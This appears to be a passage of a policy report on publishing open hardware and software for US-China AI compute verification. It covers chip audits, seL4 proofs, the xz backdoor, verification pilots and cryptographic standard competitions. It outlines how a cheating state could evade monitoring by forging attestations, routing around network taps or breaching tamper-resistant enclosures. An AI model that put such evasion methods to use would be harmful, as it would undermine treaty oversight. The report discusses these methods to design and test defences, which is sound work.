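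The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has attacked the physical chip. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how its staff exposed the silicon with acid and precision milling, then used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to disturb the chip and looked for signals that might leak its keys. The work led to several improvements, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. Neither account lists the weaknesses that the testers found. The project has published its test tools, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the experiments. (The top-level "EAL 7" certificate mentioned in the first account belongs to the laboratory site and not to the chip.)

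Caliptra is a block of circuits and firmware that manufacturers build into larger data-centre chips, including AI chips. Its design is open, although its development is not jointly international. Four American companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, founded the project. Anyone may contribute or attend meetings, but the founders decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project.

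NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* reports 26 vulnerabilities, which the developers addressed before the report came out. But that audit, which Microsoft commissioned, examined version 0.9 in August and September 2023, and CHIPS Alliance has since released version 2.1. Outsiders may also see only the flattering audits, because under the industry's SAFE audit scheme the manufacturer decides whether to publish anything (NCC Group, *OCP SAFE How To*). The developers of a treaty device could promise in advance to publish every audit.

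Newer evidence suggests that many flaws remain in both projects. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to examine OpenTitan, Caliptra and a related project, OpenPRoT. Some agents searched the source code for flaws, another tried to refute what they found, and another wrote tests to trigger the remaining flaws in the unmodified version. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. The number of distinct bugs is probably lower, since 37 of the findings come from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware. Some of the bugs are absent safeguards, which an attacker could exploit only by also carrying out a physical attack.

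The agents also missed many bugs. MacDonald and colleagues tested them on 34 security bugs in Caliptra's core firmware that the maintainers had fixed after March 2026. The agents found 17 with one AI model and 10 with another. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound, and even weaker evidence that it contains no carefully hidden backdoor.

Caliptra's maintainers, who know its code best, disagreed about what counts as a security bug. When they separately judged the same 56 findings, they agreed only about half the time, no better than chance. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own, while another also counted missing safeguards. American and Chinese auditors would also have political reasons to disagree, so the two states would need to agree on a definition before the audit starts.

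### The proofs behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps programs on the same processor apart. In a monitoring device, it could prevent the program that handles network messages from reading the private key.

The seL4 kernel's Australian developers completed their first proof in 2009. They wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do, then used proof-checking software to show that about 8,700 lines of its code always follow that specification. Later proofs showed that a kernel meeting the specification keeps programs isolated from one another and, for some processors, that the compiled file matches the source code. The proofs are public, so a foreign auditor can rerun the checker on them instead of trusting the developers.

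The auditor still has to read the proofs' assumptions, which include that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that the start-up code is correct. The proofs also do not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors read memory they should not have been able to access. seL4's developers had to add a workaround even though no step in their proofs was wrong.

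A non-profit foundation has looked after seL4 since 2020, and the kernel is in practical use. However, the proofs apply only to particular processors and settings, and the established ones cover a kernel running on a single core. Developers who move seL4 to a different chip may have to redo some of the proof work.

In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), one of the originators of the idea, is more optimistic. He argues that HACMS, a US defence research programme, showed that software can be "completely free of exploitable bugs". He expects that writing and verifying Nvidia drivers for the seL4 microkernel would still take a great deal of work, though AI may be able to do part of it. He is less sure that anyone can secure the hardware against physical attacks.

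His claim about software seems too strong, because a proof only rules out behaviour that the specification forbids. For example, Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to give them. The mistake caused no crashes, and a proof would have caught it only if somebody had specified who may give those commands.

### What publication gives an attacker

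MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details of the new flaws they found until the projects have fixed them. Some flaws may stay in chips already in use, since nobody can change a chip's circuits after manufacture. Anyone can download their tool, and a scan costs at most about $180 with the models they tried. A Prover that wants to cheat could also run it on the published design of a monitoring device.

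The usual reply is Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the machine, so that only the key has to stay secret. The principle fits treaty devices unusually well, because the Prover will have thousands of them in its own building. Keeping the design secret would slow the Prover's engineers down, but the Verifier couldn't tell when they had worked it out.

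Delaying disclosure of a flaw limits the harm it can do. Security researchers commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish after about 90 days, which is usually long enough to repair firmware. Replacing a flawed chip takes years, so the two states might need extra inspections in the meantime. But either government might cheat, and a private warning to one could help it forge evidence. The developers should therefore tell both at the same time, ideally with a repair ready, and set a publication date that neither government can postpone alone.

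Kerckhoffs's principle works less well for enclosures. Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers have a greater advantage in physical security than in cryptography, and that manufacturers commonly rely on keeping their defences secret. When they wrote in 2025, only four products had the highest rating under the relevant US standard, and their manufacturers had published little about how the products resist tampering.

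Giving each enclosure its own random secret could reduce this reliance on secrecy. Petrie and Aarne describe a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall whose electrical properties vary slightly from one device to the next. The device measures its mesh and calculates a key from the measurement. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurement, so the device can no longer produce the key. The developers could publish drawings of the mesh because the drawings do not reveal the random variations in any particular copy. The defence is incomplete because calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks, and a fine probe might read the key as it travels along a wire.

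The enclosure may not have to be perfect, though. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, the forbidden training run would occupy about 1,300 of them for the full 90 days. A Prover that used monitored chips would have to defeat that many enclosures without leaving visible damage, so an attack that works once in a laboratory but visibly damages the casing would be of little use.

Publication is also irreversible, because a government cannot recall a drawing that foreign laboratories have already copied. This is a good reason to hold back the finer details of the enclosure until friendly attackers have tested it, while publishing the requirements, chip logic and firmware from the start. The developers should announce when they will release the withheld details, or the rival may suspect that they never will.

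### The xz backdoor

Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. xz is a free data-compression program that many Linux systems include, and for years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions.

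In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data in the public repository, where it did nothing by itself. The instructions that activated it appeared only in the package that Linux distributors download to build the program. On some systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands through the remote-login service.

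Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. The backdoor had reached several test versions of Linux but few systems in everyday use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Openness helped here, but only after a stroke of luck. Freund could examine the source himself, and strangers worked out much of the mechanism within days because they had the code and its history. Before that, the malicious files had been public for weeks and no reviewer had objected.

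A reproducible build alone would not have exposed the backdoor, because everyone who started from the rigged package could have got the same rigged program. The developers of a monitoring device should build only from the repository that auditors have read and require an explanation for every file that humans cannot read. People from at least two independent organisations should approve each change. Chip-design software needs similar care, and *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) analyses supply-chain attacks on it.

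A treaty device would at least attract more attention than xz did, because a rival state has the motive and the money to study it closely. But the rival may not report what it finds. A Chinese laboratory that discovered a flaw in an American device could keep the flaw secret and use it to forge evidence, and an American laboratory could do the same with a Chinese device. The project therefore needs auditors who benefit from reporting flaws.

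Bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, provide that incentive. Apple offers up to $2 million for the most serious attacks on its products. An intelligence service could offer more, so the project should also pay full-time auditors in several countries. It could check their work by planting flaws in a private copy of the design. If the auditors found 12 of 20 planted flaws, the developers could roughly estimate what share they miss, although a professional spy's backdoor would probably be harder to find.

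### A proposal for a public research programme

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who both helped write the first FlexHEG report, propose public funding for much of this work. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they call for a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build a guarantee processor, a tamper-resistant enclosure and a secure way to update the firmware. They argue that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to do it alone, and that scattered academic grants would be too slow.

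They suggest two ways to organise the programme. The government could pay competing teams to try different approaches, as the US defence research agency DARPA does. Or it could help fund a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit with a single team and fixed technical goals, which might work faster. Either would aim to produce a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then turn it into a product using open specifications.

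Ammann and Dalrymple insist that the work be done in the open so that independent researchers can test and come to trust it. They don't discuss whether this could weaken the enclosure. They also present the technology largely as a way to spread American AI safely, partly by exporting chips with limits on their use. Beijing may be no keener on that than on the location checks in the Chip Security Act.

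The budget looks plausible for a prototype. At $300,000 per engineer per year, $30 million would pay for 100 person-years of work. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years for an open processor design and 2 to 10 for adapting existing tamper-evident enclosures, though they also want money for software that checks AI workloads automatically.

Time is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, while companies were still building the largest data centres. A three-year programme that began in early 2027 would deliver its prototype in 2030, and OpenTitan took about seven years to reach a commercial product. Many of the first monitoring devices would therefore probably have to be added to chips already in use.

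## What AI hardware research projects have published so far

Researchers working on AI verification hardware have published many reports, some software and very little hardware, partly because most of the hardware does not exist yet. Planners who want to build on this work need to distinguish files that anyone can download from those that researchers have only promised to release.

### Designs on paper

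Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEGs to be fully open source. Their three-part study is public, but it describes options and includes no circuits or firmware for engineers to check. ARIA commissioned the study while one of its authors, Dalrymple, was a programme director at the agency. If ARIA later funds a device, outsiders may have to rely on the agency to release the results voluntarily, because the British Parliament created it with an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from most public bodies.

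The FlexHEG idea is also behind its original schedule. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, predicted that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It invited funders to copy its wording into their own calls for proposals, but did not suggest that they require grantees to publish. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) assessed 20 proposed mechanisms and listed on-chip counting of operations among those that still had no working prototype. Nobody had published an estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow an AI chip, either. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counting, and that it would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

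That timetable helps explain why newer projects add equipment around existing chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a "Secure Gateway Device" that would hash all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. They set out where the device goes, which parts of each message it rewrites and how much data the Prover has to store, so another team could try to build it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Five engineers for four months, at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier, would cost $500,000, plus parts. They had not built one when they published, and they describe their work on taps inside the data centre as forthcoming.

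Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* covers the same technology. According to the blog post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, researchers had shared a more detailed technical account of network taps only among themselves while they finalised publications on the overall architecture. Researchers often work this way, but for a treaty device it means that a rival's engineers see the design only after its designers have settled many of the choices.

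Think tanks have mostly published surveys of the problem. Baker and colleagues wrote one for RAND, and Scher and Thiergart wrote one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. A third, from Oxford, is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues. All three reports are public, but none is a design that a factory could build.

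MIRI also hosts a working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which asks readers to find its mistakes and puts questions to specialists throughout. This openness is useful because it comes before anyone has paid for hardware. A Chinese engineer could object to an assumption in the draft without harm to either side, but the same objection to a finished chip might delay the programme by years.

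### Code for re-running AI work

Some of the software a Verifier would need is already public. DiFR, for example, checks that a data centre ran the model it declared. A language model picks each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A Verifier who has the seed, the input and the model can run the model again and should get almost the same words. A few will differ even if the Prover is honest, because chips round their calculations slightly differently. DiFR therefore measures how far the recorded words are from the expected ones, and a different model should give a larger gap. TOPLOC, another public program, compares compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate results.

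*Fides*, an open-source software testbed, reimplements both methods based on their source code. The official TOPLOC package failed to install on the developer's system because of a software incompatibility, so published code may still need work before an auditor can use it.

*Fides* also simulates a Prover that hides one training step in each reporting period while declaring that its chips only run finished models. The Verifier checks a random sample of the records and has about a 46% chance of noticing in any one period, so the chance of missing the cheating ten times in a row is 0.54<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.2%. But the program generates the records itself, so these figures are weak evidence about detection in a real data centre, where the Prover would try to make training look like ordinary use.

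Another method in *Fides* has a problem similar to the one in Dual_EC. The method relies on a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and whoever creates the number could keep the primes and forge proofs. The developer describes this risk in the code's documentation and suggests that several parties create the number together. Because the weakness is documented, an auditor can start examining it immediately.

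### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Amodo Design, a British engineering firm, is one of two companies that have moved on to real servers. It is building a pilot with network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm also works on power analysis and on wiping a rack's memory, which would stop a Prover from carrying a partly trained model over from one period to the next.

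Amodo's announcement describes the pilot but doesn't link to design files, mention a licence or name a funder. Amodo Design's job advertisement, *AI Verification*, says only that the firm works with governments and philanthropists, among others. The funder matters because it can often decide what the firm may publish. According to Amodo Design, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. If the government pays for such tools, it may want to influence how much the tools' developers release.

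Amodo has published some of its findings, including unwelcome ones. In an early test, wiping a rack with proof that the wipe had worked took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. It has also published a status report on the 17 pieces of engineering that its approach needs. *Fides* summarises the grades as four active, six not started and seven not on track, with memory wiping uncertain. (These add up to 18, so the summary probably counts one twice.)

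The start-up Lucid Computing makes more specific promises in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, which describes adding monitoring equipment to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. A reprogrammable chip starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs readings of its power use. Another device records network activity without keeping the content. A separate computer compares all this with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt includes a hash of the previous one so that nobody can alter the record undetected.

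The institute also runs the red team and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. The red team will try to forge attestations, fake power readings, swap the memory chip that holds the firmware and physically tamper with the equipment. Before testing begins, Lucid and the institute are to agree on rules for publishing the results, including failures. This is better than the SAFE scheme, which leaves publication to the manufacturer.

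However, Lucid does not name the institute or explain why it leaves the name out, so a Chinese reader can't tell how independent the red team is or which government pays for it. Lucid also promised to release an open-source reference architecture, vulnerability reports and the red team's methods during an 18-month project, but it had released none of them when it announced the work.

Lucid's testbed is far from what a treaty would need. The company aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. The monitored data centre from the first section has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so a consistent 10% error would amount to 2.16 million chip-hours, more than three-quarters of what a forbidden training run needs. Random errors would partly cancel out over 10,000 chips, but a bias that affected every meter would not. Lucid combines several kinds of evidence for reasons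 like this, and says that the system is not treaty-grade. The testbed also has only 16 chips, far fewer than the data centres that a treaty would cover.

Other researchers can apply to use a second Lucid site, in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers free access to anyone qualified who agrees to publish a paper, report or blog post about the outcome. The site has one cabinet and no guaranteed AI chips, so it suits experiments with cables, meters and locks better than tests of large AI workloads. A larger funder could easily copy the publication condition.

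### What Nvidia lets outsiders inspect

Nvidia's confidential computing is already in commercial use and does part of what a monitoring device would do. It protects a customer's data from the data centre's owner and lets the customer check the chip before sending anything. Each H100 chip has its own private key, installed at the factory. When the chip starts, it hashes its firmware and settings, and signs the hashes on request. The customer's software checks the signature using Nvidia's certificates and compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

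Outsiders can read the source code of Nvidia's kernel driver, which runs on the host computer, and of the tools that check the signed report. They can also build on the reports. Apus Network's *The Trust Amplifier* describes how a cryptocurrency project uses them as evidence that its chips are genuine and unaltered. But Nvidia does not publish the firmware's source code or the chip's circuits, so a matching hash does little to reassure a government that distrusts Nvidia.

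In 2025 Zhongshu Gu and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to work out from the outside how Nvidia's system operates. The kernel driver was the only open-source component they could modify for their experiments. They pieced the rest together from scattered documents and could offer only informed speculation about some parts. They still found security weaknesses, which they reported to Nvidia. Outside testing can therefore be useful even when firmware is closed, though a thorough search for a backdoor becomes much harder.

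The H100 also has built-in counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and data exchanged with other chips. They could help with compute accounting, but Ansari points out that software accesses them through the firmware and that Nvidia designed them for debugging. A Verifier who relied on them would have to trust both the closed firmware and counters that were not designed to resist tampering.

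Nvidia has taken a similar approach with Fleet Intelligence, its software that estimates where chips are. In December 2025, Nvidia said it planned to publish the source code of the program that customers install. Customers could use the code to see what data leaves the data centre, but not what Nvidia's servers do with that data or whether the data from the firmware is accurate.

This affects the pilots too. Lucid plans to publish its architecture, but it relies on attestation by commercial processors, including Nvidia's, to show which model is loaded. An auditor could examine everything Lucid wrote and still have to trust Nvidia's firmware. To address this, Lucid avoids depending on a single root of trust, so that a false attestation might show up in the network or power data. The red team has not yet shown how often this would catch one.

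### The projects compared

The table covers only disclosed projects. A defence laboratory or intelligence agency may have built something better and not published it, so a project's absence from the table is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

| Project | Funder or host | Public so far | Licence | Not public, and any reason given | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG reports | ARIA | Three reports | No code or hardware files to license | No device to publish | None apparent |
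| Secure Gateway Device | Researchers from MATS, Oxford, SaferAI, RWTH Aachen and elsewhere | Specification with cost and storage estimates | Authors hold the copyright | Work on taps inside the data centre; forthcoming | No Chinese institution among the authors' affiliations |
| RAND, Oxford and MIRI reports | The three institutes | Reports and a working draft | Text only | No device to publish | No Chinese state body among the publishers |
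| *Fides* | Independent developer | Source code, 108 tests, documentation | MIT, which allows almost any reuse | No hardware; outside the project's scope | None mentioned |
| Amodo's pilot | Not named | Outline, status report, memory-wiping test | None announced | Design files and pilot results; no reason given | None mentioned |
| Lucid's testbed | Unnamed government-funded institute | Plan, claims to test, targets, list of attacks | Open-source release promised | Results and design files, as work has only begun; the host's name, without a reason | None mentioned |
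| Nvidia's confidential computing | Nvidia | Kernel driver, checking tools, reference hashes | MIT and GPL for the driver | Firmware source and chip circuits; proprietary | None announced |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia | Description of the service | Open-source customer program promised in December 2025 | Software on Nvidia's servers; proprietary | None announced |

### Which layers are open

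Developers are most open about requirements, threat models and methods for checking declared work, which several teams have published in enough detail for a rival to criticise. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish circuits and firmware for a root of trust, but neither was designed for treaty verification. Published work on enclosures includes descriptions and some research, but very little that a foreign laboratory could build and attack for itself.

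AI hardware research projects have published the least about installation. *Fides* lists six of the 17 tasks in Amodo's status report as entirely physical, including the optical taps, their installation and the physical security of the site. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo grades installation and physical security as not on track, and nobody has started attacking the systems that re-run declared work. Weak installation or physical security would let a cheating Prover run a cable around the tap or feed a meter a false signal.

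Nvidia has chosen not to release the source code for its firmware. The missing enclosure designs and test results mostly don't exist yet, but projects could produce them with more money and time. A rival can't easily tell from outside whether something is being withheld or hasn't been made yet. To make this clear, each project could publish a list of what it has not released, with the reason and expected release date for each item.

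Neither Amodo nor Lucid mentions an audit by a rival state. The nearest equivalent is the Chinese regulator's demand that Nvidia explain the H20, but the demand does not appear to have led to published findings. The outside tests of open hardware described so far came from companies and institutes in the United States and Europe. Chinese laboratories may well have studied the public designs too without saying so.

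## Choosing designs through open international competitions

An open competition gives experts a reason to attack published designs they might otherwise ignore, because breaking a rival's entry improves the chances of their own. Cryptographers have chosen major standards this way since the 1990s, mostly in competitions run by the US standards agency NIST, and Chinese researchers have taken part as both designers and attackers. Choosing a secure enclosure this way would be harder, because attackers need physical copies and usually destroy them.

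### How NIST chose AES

NIST settled the requirements for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most web traffic today, before it called for entries. It announced the project in January 1997, took public comments, held a workshop and issued the formal call that September. According to *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999), the winning cipher had to be public and free for anyone in the world to use. Entrants submitted a full specification, working code and the reasons for their design.

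In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 entries from around the world and invited everyone to attack them. Over the next eight months, researchers submitted 28 papers for a conference and 56 further sets of comments, and NIST put them all online.

Attackers seldom break a good cipher outright, so they usually start with weakened versions. A cipher like AES repeats the same scrambling step several times, in what are called rounds. If 10 rounds are enough to resist every known attack and the designers specify 12, the cipher has a security margin of 20%. Serpent, one of the entries, used twice as many rounds as its designers believed necessary, which made it slow.

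In August 1999, NIST cut the entries to five and published an assessment of every one submitted. Researchers had reported major attacks on five of the rejected entries, and NIST had confirmed three of these itself. It rejected the other five on their overall records. Nechvatal and colleagues acknowledge that NIST could not have used a formula to choose, partly because some entries had attracted no comments on their security, and nobody could tell whether those entries were strong or had just received little study.

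The second round lasted until May 2000. The NSA helped openly by simulating the finalists in hardware, and NIST published the agency's report and circuit descriptions. In October NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over three American finalists and Serpent. NIST (2001) published its reasons in a final report. It also took comments on a draft standard before issuing the final version in late 2001.

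In 2003 the US government approved AES for its own top secret information. Other governments could then see that the US was relying on the cipher too, which is better evidence of good faith than an assurance. The host of a hardware competition could provide similar evidence by installing the winning enclosure in its own data centres first.

### SHA-3 and the post-quantum competition

NIST later used the same procedure to choose a hash function, SHA-3, and several *post-quantum* algorithms, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

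| | AES | SHA-3 | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal call | September 1997 | November 2007 | December 2016 |
| Entries | 15 accepted | 64 received, 51 accepted | 82 received, 69 accepted |
| Left in later rounds | 5 | 14, then 5 | 26, then 15 |
| Selection | October 2000 | October 2012 | Four algorithms in July 2022, a fifth in March 2025 |
| Standard | December 2001 | August 2015 | First three in August 2024 |
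| Winners | Two Belgians | Three Belgians and an Italian | International teams, mostly at European institutions |

The SHA-3 competition began because the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun and her colleagues had found a serious weakness in SHA-1, the hash function the US government was using. During the competition, TU Graz's public website *The SHA-3 Zoo* listed the best known attack on each entry and rated how practical it was, so newcomers could see what others had already tried.

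*Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012) states that any of the five finalists would have been acceptable, and that researchers had analysed the winner, Keccak, in somewhat less depth than three of the others. NIST could not tell volunteers which designs to attack, but the organisers of a hardware competition could pay laboratories to analyse every entry in equal depth.

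After Keccak won, NIST proposed in 2013 to change its settings, which would have made it faster but somewhat reduced its theoretical security. Keccak's designers supported the idea, but the Snowden documents had just come out and critics suspected the NSA was involved. NIST went back to the original settings. The rules for a treaty device should specify beforehand who may alter the winning design, and any altered design should face another round of attacks.

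Chinese researchers have done well in the post-quantum competition. A team mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached the second round, according to *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) in China and the Development of PQC in Tongsuo* (Wang, 2025), a talk by an engineer at the Chinese company Ant Group. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University says that Jintai Ding, a mathematician there, is a core designer of Kyber, the first encryption algorithm that NIST selected. Ding and his colleagues also found a way to forge signatures for another entry, LUOV, within 210 minutes.

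### The late break of SIKE

SIKE was a post-quantum entry based on a method published in 2011. To agree on a key, two people start from the same elliptic curve. Each follows a secret route through an enormous network of related curves and publishes the curve where it ends. Each also publishes where the route sends certain fixed points on the starting curve, so that both can reach a common destination. Researchers had suspected for years that these extra points might help an attacker, but had broken only variants of the method.

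On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition for a fourth round. About four weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, showed how to find the secret route. The attacker guesses a small piece of the route and uses the extra points to join two curves into a more complicated surface. At the next stage the surface splits back into two curves if the guess was right, and almost never otherwise. The attacker can therefore recover the route piece by piece, which took about an hour on a single processor core for the smallest version of SIKE in the competition. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

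SIKE had survived more than four years of public review, although the theorem behind the attack had been in print since 1997. Rainbow, which Ding helped to design, got further and was a finalist when Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in February 2022 with a weekend of computation on a laptop. The competition worked in both cases, since NIST had not standardised either algorithm, but the next such flaw could be discovered after standardisation.

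China's separate national competition did not reveal the problem earlier. According to Wang, it launched in 2018 and awarded a second prize to SIAKE, whose security rests on the same kind of secret route. Running two competitions therefore offers limited protection if the experts in both have read the same papers and overlook the same weaknesses.

Choosing a second algorithm that works on different principles offers better protection. NIST's fifth post-quantum choice, HQC, is a backup for Kyber and uses different mathematics. Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization* that NIST also opened another competition for signature algorithms in 2022, because most of its first choices relied on one kind of mathematics. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists the remaining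 entries, two of which Ding helped to design. The teams may revise their entries before another round of attack, which NIST (2026) expects to last about two years.

A backup would matter even more for enclosures, which no software update can repair.

### Why ISO rejected Simon and Speck

The NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices such as sensors, in June 2013, the month of the first Snowden reports. Researchers wrote dozens of papers about the ciphers, and none broke the full versions. The United States still struggled to get them into ISO's international standard for lightweight ciphers, on which countries vote through their national standards bodies.

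Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all friendly to the United States, feared that the NSA knew how to break the ciphers. Critics also complained that the NSA's original paper said little about why it had made its design choices. The agency dropped the smallest versions and published more of its reasoning, but ISO's cryptographers rejected both ciphers in 2018. (A different ISO committee accepted them for radio tags that same year.)

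The NSA offered Simon and Speck as finished designs, without a competition, and explained them fully only after other countries had become suspicious. A competition would have required designers to explain their choices from the start and produced alternatives for comparison. That might not have been enough to win acceptance, though, because much of the objection was to the NSA rather than to the ciphers.

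### China's own selections

China designs its own ciphers and has had more success with them at ISO. It kept one, SM4, secret until 2006, and ISO adopted it in 2021. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' slide presentation *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026) lists five Chinese algorithms in ISO standards. A design can therefore win international acceptance without an open competition.

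The same institute launched China's new competition on 5 February 2025. It asked people in any country to comment on draft requirements, then accepted public-key algorithms and hash functions from 9 October 2025 to 30 June 2026. It encourages international design teams and promises public review, with a report after each round. The written procedure is close to NIST's. In the Chinese text of the slides, however, the institute reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms, which the English text omits. Foreign cryptographers who remember the argument over Keccak will want to know how the institute intends to use that right.

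China also has a technical argument for choosing its own designs. Kyber gets its small size from *algebraic lattices*, which have extra mathematical structure. Wang Xiaoyun told Laurie Chen of Reuters in March 2026 that international standards built on them "have some degree of security degradation". She prefers designs without the structure, such as the Chinese algorithm Scloud+, but these need larger keys. At the lowest security level, a Scloud+ public key takes up 7,200 bytes and a Kyber key takes up 800. China's requirements are also stricter than NIST's. They include a 512-bit security level, according to *DTRU* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), while NIST's highest level is comparable to a 256-bit key.

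Chinese researchers continue to test foreign algorithms. According to XJTLU (2026), Ding's laboratory recently solved Kyber-256-k1, the hardest Kyber challenge known to have been solved. The challenge is a scaled-down version of Kyber, so the standard is still unbroken, but such results help show how much security margin it has. *Breaking the KAZ Suite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that another Chinese team broke all four algorithms that a Malaysian group had submitted to Malaysia's national selection.

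Even if Kyber survives all this, China may never adopt it as a national standard. Australia, Belgium and Canada are following NIST's selection, while GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* describes China's choice of algorithms as "China Specific". Wang Xiaoyun expects Chinese national standards within about three years.

Individual companies are more flexible. Wang reports that Chinese post-quantum products mainly support NIST's algorithms, and that Ant Group's open-source library, Tongsuo, can combine a Chinese signature with one of NIST's. In *SM4th and uBlockith* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Wang and other Ant Group researchers build post-quantum signatures from Chinese ciphers with a technique that FAEST, one of the nine entries in NIST's signature competition, also uses.

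A monitoring device could use Tongsuo's approach and sign each report twice, once with a Chinese algorithm and once with an American one. The Verifier would accept the report only if both signatures were valid, so anyone trying to forge a report by breaking the mathematics would have to break both algorithms. The second signature would add a few thousand bytes to each report, and the two governments would not have to agree on a single algorithm.

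Doubling an enclosure is harder. Aarne and Petrie consider placing one enclosure inside another, but a single design that both states trust would be simpler, so a competition to find such a design may be worthwhile.

### What changes for hardware

Small hardware competitions already work. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British company that makes small computers, offered $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret stored in its new RP2350 chip, and later doubled the prize. Four entrants succeeded within five months. Two disturbed the power supply, one used a laser, and one exposed the chip's memory with an ion beam. The chip cost about a dollar, so contestants could afford to ruin many.

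An enclosure for an AI chip might cost thousands of dollars, and an attempt to drill through it usually destroys it, so few people could afford to take part. The organisers would have to supply samples, ration them and pay laboratories to test them.

The results would also be harder to interpret. Anyone can rerun the attack on SIKE and get the same answer, but drilling through a sensor mesh depends on skill, equipment and luck. If a laboratory fails, the enclosure may be strong or the laboratory may lack the right ion beam. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck, but they cannot show that the success rate is zero. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 60 attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time, because 0.95<sup>60</sup> is about 0.05. Sixty failures in a row would therefore only make a success rate well above 5% unlikely.

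A 5% attack success rate may be low enough for a treaty. A Prover that attacked all 10,000 enclosures in the monitored data centre would damage 9,500 and defeat about 500, well short of the roughly 1,300 it needs. However, this holds only if failed attempts leave visible marks and the attackers don't improve. If a laboratory discovered a reliable method, the success rate could jump from near zero to near 100%, much as it did with SIKE.

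Design files also can't show how well a factory will make the enclosure. An entrant could polish its competition samples by hand or rely on skills that aren't recorded in the drawings.

### An example competition for a secure enclosure

The figures below are illustrative, and a real programme would need to revise them with hardware laboratories. The goal is an enclosure that an attacker cannot open without destroying the key inside or leaving marks an inspector can see.

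| Stage | Months | Entries | Samples per entry | Attack budget per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and publish requirements | 6 | | | |
| Design | 12 | 16 submitted | | |
| Review of drawings and reasons | 4 | 16 cut to 8 | None | $50,000 |
| First attack | 9 | 8 cut to 3 | 40 | $300,000, split between two laboratories |
| Redesign | 6 | 3 | | |
| Final attack | 12 | 3 | 140 | $2 million, split between four laboratories |
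| Decision and final report | 3 | 1 or 2 chosen | | |

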